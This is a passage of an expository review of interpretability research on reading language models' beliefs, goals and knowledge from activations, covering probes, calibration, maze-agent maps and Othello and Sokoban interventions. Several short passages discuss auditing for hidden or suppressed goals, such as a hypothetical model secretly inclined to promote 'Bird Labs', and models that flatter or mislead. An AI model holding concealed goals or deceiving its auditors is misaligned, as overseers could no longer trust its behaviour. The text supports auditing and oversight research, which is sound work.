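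Armstrong and Mindermann found that an agent's behaviour fits the opposite goal just as well if we suppose that the agent reliably acts against its own interests. For an interpretationist, an agent that always acts against a goal doesn't have that goal, because approximate rationality is part of what having a goal means. This rules out the reversed explanations, but it doesn't settle which of two sensible explanations is correct.

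Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism doesn't require a belief to have any particular counterpart inside the agent. Activations may still help an interpretationist predict what the agent would do on untried inputs, and if she follows Lewis, they are part of what she has to make sense of. She could also exclude Block's machine by adding a condition on how an agent produces its behaviour, but then two agents with the same behaviour could have different beliefs.

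### Does one degree of belief explain a model's answers?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game with secret roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions in separate prompts. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 required a decision that depended on that likelihood.

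They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

odds of choosing "yes" = *a* × (*z* / (1 − *z*))<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each decision and *b* is positive. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 2. The model then says "yes" 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2, 50% when *z* is 1/3 and 80% when *z* is 0.5. A larger *b* makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. The formula matters because a single number could encode any behaviour at all if we allowed an arbitrary rule for reading it. Here, a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely.

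To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking the model was a good way to measure its belief.

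The researchers also described the same choice in different ways. Acting when the probability is above one-third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed almost no such effect.

In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein considered this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. The newer results make it less of a threat for beliefs, at least in one-off decisions. We learn less from them about goals, because the prompts set the task and often the payoffs. The experiments also gave the models no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and an auditor would most want to look at activations when a model has such a reason.

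Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to a model or to one conversation with it. They had each of two models write out its reasoning about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs about the same question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent, and Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

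Chalmers distinguishes beliefs we have all the time, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements we are making at the moment. In a network, the weights would store the lasting beliefs and the activations would carry the current judgements. A probe on activations could therefore detect what a model is judging in one conversation and miss most of what it believes.

### Belief as an internal representation

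Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think that a belief requires an internal state that represents what the agent believes and has the right effects on its reasoning and actions. Block's machine stores sentences about Paris, but nothing in it represents Paris and guides what it says across different conversations. Some AI agents keep a written memory that they consult before acting. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are sentences in that memory, and the best candidates for its desires are sentences beginning "You desire that". An auditor could read these sentences directly, without probing the agent's activations.

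To interpret activations, we first need to know what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers divides most answers into those based on information and those based on use. On the first view, a neuron that fires when an edge is in view represents edges. On the second, if strengthening a state makes a system seek out cats, that is evidence that the state represents cats. Many theories now combine the two, because theories based on information work badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

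In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the reading is mostly right about things the model ought to know. We require it because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. Davidson and Lewis made a similar assumption about people, because we can't begin to interpret a stranger unless we assume she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. We can test accuracy only on questions with agreed answers.

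*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. If a probe finds that the model believes Paris is in France and believes Proust was French, it should also find that the model believes the two claims joined by "and", in either order. A reading that changed when "the cup is to the right of the dog" was reworded as "the dog is to the left of the cup" would depend on the wording. The failures of contrast-consistent search showed that many properties besides belief can pass this test.

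*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading beliefs works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, we couldn't trust a probe on subjects where we had no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense, but a probe would find no single representation of them. Probes' trouble with negated statements is weak evidence that this happens.

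*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to work out what to write, much as an agent relies on its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Suppose we change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. This is harder to test when we don't know the model's goals. True beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a dishonest one to deceive them, so the same change in belief could have opposite effects on what they say.

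Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They recommend looking for them anyway, mainly because language models' behaviour seemed to be such poor evidence of what they believe. We can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's experiments undermine part of this argument, because capable models responded to imaginary bets much as their stated probabilities would suggest. But such experiments wouldn't reveal the beliefs of a model that gives false probabilities and bets accordingly.

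### Whether goals are inside the agent

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a network's attitudes, meaning a statement together with whether the system believes it, wants it or is supposing it. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. He argues that researchers need more than a list of active concepts, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need more than the complete statement, because a system can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they change, such as a goal of winning a chess game, followed by 80% confidence that a certain move will win it.

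Current tools cannot yet do this. Probes can find belief-like states, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and some of their features are hard to classify. For example, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone might represent the concept of flattery or the goal of flattering, or it might accompany the behaviour without representing either.

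*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, challenges the assumption that there is a definite goal to find. Suppose a mouse runs towards some cheese. It may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could replace the cheese with mozzarella and see what the mouse does, but a more specific goal will always fit everything we have seen so far. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well some model of an agent fits the system, and that several models may fit equally well.

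They have two further objections to looking inside. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for cheese while representing only something yellow. Its activations would then show a search for yellow things, and we would need to know about its surroundings to say it was looking for cheese. Chalmers takes a similar worry seriously and would let the interpreter use facts about the environment as well.

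To support their view, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes on activations, because the same calculation can be stored in many arrangements of weights. Separately trained networks needn't share an arrangement, whereas researchers usually train and use a probe on the same network. The two "goals" were also easy to tell apart from behaviour, since anyone could have given the networks some examples to sort.

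As biological evidence, they cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked how far an animal had progressed through a task, in a way that could serve several different goals. They take this to suggest that an animal can behave purposefully without representing its goal. If so, a probe for the goal itself might find nothing. But researchers discovered this by recording from inside the brain, so the study is hardly a reason to stop examining internal activity.

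### When a reading contradicts complete behaviour

Suppose a complete table of a model's behaviour contains no input that leads the model to favour Bird Labs, but a well-tested probe indicates that the model has the goal of promoting Bird Labs.

A behaviourist would have to say that the probe is wrong, and so would an interpretationist who follows Davidson. If two interpretations fitted the table equally well, neither could use the probe to decide which was correct. They would say the same about the two medical systems that supposedly disagree only about harm. An interpretationist who follows Lewis could use the activations to choose between the interpretations.

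For a representationalist, whether the model has the goal depends on what the state does. If nothing later in the network responds to the state, it fails the condition of use, and the probe has probably found information that the model ignores. But the state might push the model towards recommending Bird Labs while another mechanism cancels the push every time. The model would then recommend Bird Labs if that mechanism were switched off. The complete table wouldn't show this, because it covers every possible input but no interventions on activations. Like Putnam's silent sufferers, the model would have the state and a way of suppressing its effects on behaviour. A representationalist could say that the model has the goal, while a behaviourist could say only that it would acquire the goal if somebody altered the model.

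Conversely, a model can behave exactly as if it believed something when researchers find no representation of that belief. A behaviourist would say the model has the belief. A representationalist would deny this if there really were no representation, as in Block's machine. But a failed search wouldn't prove there was none, because the model might store the belief in a form the probe can't read.

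Rajcic and Søgaard would not expect either kind of evidence to reveal the one true goal. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are partly about words. An auditor could warn, without using the word "goal", that the model contains a suppressed tendency to promote Bird Labs and that further training might release it.

In practice, no auditor has the complete table of how a model responds to every input. If a probe indicates a goal that the model hasn't acted on in her tests, the model may still act on it in response to an input she hasn't tried. Even a strict behaviourist would therefore have a reason to take the probe's result seriously, as a prediction about what the model would do.

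## Facts a model knows but does not state

Factual questions are useful for comparing activations with behaviour because we can look up the right answers. If a model answers wrongly but a probe on its activations picks out the right answer, the model seems to know something it doesn't say. Its behaviour might also reveal this knowledge, so we have to check its output probabilities as well as its reply, and test whether it answers correctly when we reword the question or let it reason first.

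### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair every correct answer *a* with every plausible incorrect answer *b*. If *S* is some way of using the model to score answers, then

K(*q*) = (number of pairs in which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (total number of pairs).

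K is essentially an AUROC for a single question, so random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*External* scores may use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model would generate the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has processed the question and answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

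One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored three of the six candidate answers.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
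| K for these three | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Across all six candidates, K is 3/8 when answers are scored by the probability of generating them, 5/8 with P(True) and 1 with the probe. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" highest, but at only 0.465. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can count as knowing an answer perfectly even if the probe rates that answer as more likely wrong than right.

### Results from three small models

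Gekhman and colleagues tested three models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. These are hard to guess because there are so many possible answers. For each question, they collected each model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. Another model graded the answers. In 64% of cases the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

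The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores, for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to an increase from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. A probe is less useful in practice when the right answer is missing from the samples, because it can't pick that answer. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer.

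### Was the comparison fair?

The probe was trained on 4,000 answers labelled as correct or incorrect, while the external scores had no training. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe can't simply have memorised the facts. But it might have learned to recognise the form of a correct answer. In its training data, each correct answer was the model's top choice and matched the reference exactly, whereas each incorrect one was sampled at a setting that makes the output much more random. A probe that partly detected well-formed answers would have an advantage with the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. It can't just have learned which answers the model is most likely to give, since it sometimes gave its top rank to an answer that the model almost never gives.

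One way to test how much the probe's success depends on the model under study is to train another probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related task, predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On full test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own, partly because models tend to succeed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. So activations contain something specific to a model's factual knowledge, but much of a probe's success can come from recognising easy questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations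 improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt.

A second difficulty is that the definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with only three. They also asked the models to state a numerical score, but this worked badly. P(True) was the best external score in every setting, and it is the reason Llama's gap was so small. They used only one wording of the P(True) prompt and one phrasing of each question, so a better prompt might have closed more of the gap.

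The 9% figure also mixes two comparisons: activations against behaviour, and recognition against recall. A model has to recall an answer to generate it, but the probe reads activations from an input that already contains the answer. People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and a behavioural test is enough to show this. P(True) is therefore the fairer comparison, because the model is given the answer there too.

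### Knowledge in the output probabilities

Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 96%.

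The model computes its output probabilities from scores. The score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no", but the difference was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. This difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 89%, so the model mostly ranked the conclusions correctly but used the wrong threshold for answering "yes". A better threshold, chosen using other problems, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect. Letting it reason before answering raised accuracy to 90%, which matched the probe.

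The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from about 8 points of AUROC in this model to less than 1 in a version with 8 billion parameters. But the probe was still about 12 points better when the smallest model had to work out where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid.

These results undermine claims that rest on comparing a probe with a model's text. They don't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who had already compared their probe with output probabilities. K also depends only on the order of the answers, so moving a threshold can't change it. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and found that ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as activations did, or better.

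### Getting the facts out without a probe

Behavioural experiments can also bring out facts that a model fails to give when asked directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article, covering two phrasings and both directions (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

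GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article presented a fact, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

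The lead researcher on *Inside-Out* has since reached a similar result. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave the same four types of question and a harder set to models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off. On the harder set, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in many attempts.

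Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on the four types of question rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The content of the reasoning also helped. Models often listed related facts before answering. Giving Gemini a short list of these facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the benefit, even after the researchers had removed statements that gave away the answer.

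Training on outputs can also help. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's rare correct answers, and the model then recalled those facts reliably. The right answer has to turn up occasionally for this to work, so there is little to reward if a fact never appears in 1,000 samples. Training on other facts may still help. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that training on rare facts brought out common ones that the researchers couldn't extract before. The common facts involved different kinds of relationship from those in training, so the model probably knew them already.

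The evidence now suggests that much of what a probe finds can also be found through behaviour, but it doesn't establish the proportion. The most direct test would take the answers that a probe ranks first but the model never generates, and count how many the same model gives when it reasons or gets a better prompt. Most comparisons with probes use models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, partly because outsiders can't read the activations of models such as GPT-5. The best evidence about larger models is therefore behavioural, and it can't rule out that they also know facts that no prompt has yet brought out.

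### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A model's confidence may also be a poor guide to how likely its answers are to be right. The usual measure of this is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers with similar confidence. A model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared a probe with the confidence that reasoning models state. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets. The table shows calibration errors for Qwen3-14B, in percentage points.

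| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 17.8 | 54.2 |
| Stated, then rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 1.3 | 27.4 |
| Probe | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Stated, after training on whether answers were correct | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Stated, after training on the probe's scores | 1.2 | 9.9 |

Rescaling the model's stated confidence worked as well as the probe on TriviaQA, but much less well on the other datasets. Training the model on whether its answers were correct, without using activations, closed most of the remaining gap, though the probe was still the most accurate on those datasets. A large part of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from labelled examples, which can also improve the model's own statements.

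A score can be better calibrated without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model's activations had almost the same AUROC as the model's stated probabilities (75.6% and 75.8%), but less than half the calibration error. For some small models, probes improve both calibration and AUROC. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports AUROCs of 60–80% for probes on questions where stated confidence was close to chance, though the uncertainty in the output probabilities was also much more informative than the stated confidence.

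The probe of Xi and colleagues mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 65%, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. This seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, but the methods differ. Xi and colleagues read the activations just before the model wrote its answer, and trained the probe on both questions the model knew and ones it didn't. Gekhman and colleagues read them after the answer, and trained mostly on questions the model knew, because they worried that a probe would otherwise learn to recognise which questions the model knew.

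Neither approach offers much protection when a model is confidently wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that false answers based on strong associations can involve nearly the same internal processes as true ones, so the activations mainly show that the model is recalling something. Xi and colleagues saw the same problem in a multiple-choice test. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer regardless of how the options were ordered, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. If the model believed those answers, the high score may be an accurate measure of its beliefs, but it doesn't help detect the mistakes.

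## Reading a navigating agent's map and plan, and testing the reading

Suppose we tell an agent to reach a goal square in a maze, and it turns left when the shortest route goes right. It may not be trying to reach the goal, it may be trying but be bad at finding routes, or it may have planned well from a wrong picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish the last possibility from the other two by reading the agent's picture of the maze from its activations.

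"Behaviour" here means the moves an agent makes, including those in experiments that alter the maze. Output probabilities and written reasoning are mentioned separately.

### The agent's moves

The agent was gpt-oss-20b, which saw the whole maze as text at every step. The researchers had first tried hiding the parts it hadn't yet seen, but it kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, did the same. Showing the whole maze removed poor memory and poor exploration as possible causes of a mistake.

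The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open rooms to mazes without loops, and ran the agent ten times on each. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms, but a third of its moves were wrong in the mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent that pursues the goal with limited skill would behave like this, but so would one that represents larger and more complicated mazes less accurately.

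Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key on it 67% of the time.

This could look like a second goal. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions could also be the cause, because they explained how keys open doors and stressed that the agent had to pick up the key first. Running the same grids without those instructions would help separate the two explanations, and would not require reading activations.

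### Decoding the maze

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read the agent's picture of the maze from activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. The probe also receives the coordinates of one square and predicts whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lies outside the grid. Applying it to every square produces a map.

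A small neural network used as the probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids, which the researchers take as a sign that the model stores the maze non-linearly. But a linear probe would do badly even if the activations stored the goal's row and column in the simplest possible form, because it adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates and has no way to compare the activations with the coordinates.

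The decoded maps are blurred. The probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 83–99% of the time, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned about its move, perhaps because the model no longer needed the whole maze once it had chosen a direction.

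We can't tell from this whether the model's map is blurry or only the probe's reading of it. The exact maze was in the prompt, and the model can use any part of the prompt while it reasons and chooses a move. The last three tokens may hold a rough summary that the model hardly uses.

### Do the maps explain the mistakes?

If the agent really acts on a faulty map, its wrong moves should make sense on that map. Arghal and colleagues tested this by finding the shortest routes on each decoded map and calculating

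recovery = (moves wrong in the true maze but right on the decoded map) / (all moves wrong in the true maze).

The average across grid sizes was 57.9%. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can account for a substantial share of the agent's failures.

However, recovery counts only the moves that the true maze fails to explain. The decoded maps also fail to explain many moves that are right in the true maze. The table shows both, per 1,000 moves. The last two columns follow from the percentages in the paper.

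| Squares per side | Right in true maze | Right on decoded map | Right only on decoded map | Right only in true maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 973 | 901 | 13 | 85 |
| 9 | 952 | 882 | 20 | 90 |
| 11 | 841 | 773 | 118 | 186 |
| 13 | 794 | 785 | 133 | 142 |
| 15 | 787 | 785 | 128 | 130 |

Overall, 86.9% of the agent's moves were right in the true maze and 82.5% were right on the decoded map. The maze in the prompt is therefore a better predictor of the agent's moves than the map decoded from its activations, though there is almost no difference on the largest grids.

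Some recovery would also happen by luck. If the goal is above the agent and to its right in an open room, two of the four possible moves are correct. Many wrong moves will therefore look correct on a map that puts the goal in the wrong place, whether or not the agent represents the goal there. To find out how much of the 57.9% is luck, we would have to compare the decoded maps with maps that contain equally large errors in random places. Recovery was lowest, at 37.4%, in the mazes without loops, where the agent made the most mistakes. Walls largely determine the route in those mazes, and the probe reads walls less accurately than anything else.

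Arghal and colleagues point out that a single best guess discards the uncertainty in the decoded map. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the agent's moves better than the true maze did. But a move is more likely to count as right when more positions are allowed, and the true maze was scored with only the actual positions. A fairer test would give the true maze the same number of candidate positions, spread around the actual ones.

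The agent's written reasoning would be another useful comparison. If the model writes that the goal is in column 5 when it is in column 6, a reader can see the mistake without a probe.

### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same kind of activations. The decoder predicts all ten at once, so it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the best decoder got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning worked better, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

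The figure for the next move shows that the activations contain the information, but not that we need the activations to get it. By that point the output probabilities almost determine the move, so they would predict it far better than the decoder does.

The longer predictions are more interesting, because the model hasn't yet produced those moves. Random guessing would get five moves in a row right about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could easily beat that by picking up only the general direction and repeating it, since routes often run straight for several squares. A larger decoder did no better than a medium-sized one, which is some evidence that the decoder isn't solving the maze itself. But with only 3,000 runs to train on, the larger decoder may have overfitted.

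### Editing the board in an Othello network

None of these results shows that the agent uses the maps or plans the probes find. Testing that requires intervening on the activations. An early and influential example used networks trained on the board game Othello.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as E3, and it learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that opened with C5 did almost as well on the full range of games, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

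A non-linear probe could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might itself compute the board from the moves. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read, though the network might still not have used this information.

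The intervention goes as follows:

1. Give the network the moves of an unfinished game, and use the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. Choose a disc to change, say the one on E6, from white to black.
3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads a black disc on E6 and the rest of the board as before.
4. Let the network continue to the next layer, adjust the activations there too, and repeat this up to the last layer.
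5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

The repetition in step 4 matters because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In an example from the paper, the network changed the disc back in the next layer, and stopped doing so only after several edits.

The edited network averaged 0.12 errors in its list of legal moves when judged by the edited board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Those boards are especially informative because no sequence of legal moves could have shown how the network handles them.

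In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used a linear probe that labels discs as "mine" or "yours". This largely answers the worry that the probe itself computes the board. They also showed that moving the activations along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

An Othello network only predicts legal moves, so it has to track the board but doesn't need a goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game that requires planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers didn't build in a model of the game or a planning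 procedure.

The agent's activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. The labels came from what the agent went on to do. Probes trained on the activations did far better than linear probes trained on the board itself, so the agent had done most of the computation needed to find the route.

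Anyone with a copy of the agent could discover its route by letting it play, but the activations also show how it arrives at that route before it moves. In some examples, the decoded plan extended forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two parts met. In others, the agent seemed to form a short route, find that it wouldn't work and switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plans became more accurate with each round of computation.

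To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. They also changed the activations of one square at the start of the long route, adding a direction that pointed the agent or the box along that route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random directions of similar size. The table shows the success rates.

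| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random directions is necessary because disturbing the right squares with a random direction was often enough to make the agent take the longer route. But the results varied widely from one random direction to another, while the probe's directions worked much more reliably. The agent still solved the puzzle, so the change affected its route and not its ability or its aim.

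### Interventions in the grid world

Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary intervention on their own agent in 7 by 7 grids. They made pairs of mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and that called for different moves. They copied activations from the run on one maze into the run on the other. If the model relied on the copied activations to choose its move, the move should have changed.

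Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. These attempts covered an early, a middle and a late layer, and four places in the text, including the tokens where the probes had read the map. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the tokens that spell out the maze or at the one just before the move. This is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze, which is a behavioural experiment. Replacing every layer just before the move copies a decision the model has already made.

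The agent may still use its map despite these failures. In the Othello network, later layers could undo a change to a single layer, and the same may have happened here. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers. But we have much less reason to believe that this agent acts on its decoded map than that the Othello network uses its board. A closer equivalent of the Othello test would be to move the goal on the decoded map, keep it there through all the later layers, and check whether the agent heads for the new position. Without that test, the recovery figure shows only that some of the agent's mistakes fit the decoded maps.

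### What an intervention proves

We measure an intervention's effect by what the network then does, so we still rely on behaviour. But interventions let us observe behaviour that no input would produce.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim about a network's internals. A probe supports a claim about association, for example that we can read the goal's position from a certain layer. An intervention supports a claim about effects, for example that changing this layer changes the agent's moves in the mazes we tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that the agent would have turned right this time if it had represented the goal in the correct place. We need this kind of claim to explain a wrong turn, and it requires the most evidence. We can rerun the same maze with the goal's position corrected in the agent's activations,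 but we also have to decide what to hold fixed, such as whether later layers may change the position back.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. A common mistake is to show that changing some part of a network can change its behaviour, then call that part "the" mechanism. Changing the part may be enough to change the behaviour, but the part may not be necessary for it, because another part could produce the same effect.

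Intervening on part of a model can also have a large effect even when that part holds no information about the matter being studied. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about another country also had almost no effect, because the values are nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons to answer, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about any particular country.

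If an agent gets lost when we delete some of its activations, we can't conclude that its map was stored there. The Othello and Sokoban results are better evidence because the edits produced specific new moves that the researchers had predicted from the content of each edit.

### When several explanations pass the same test

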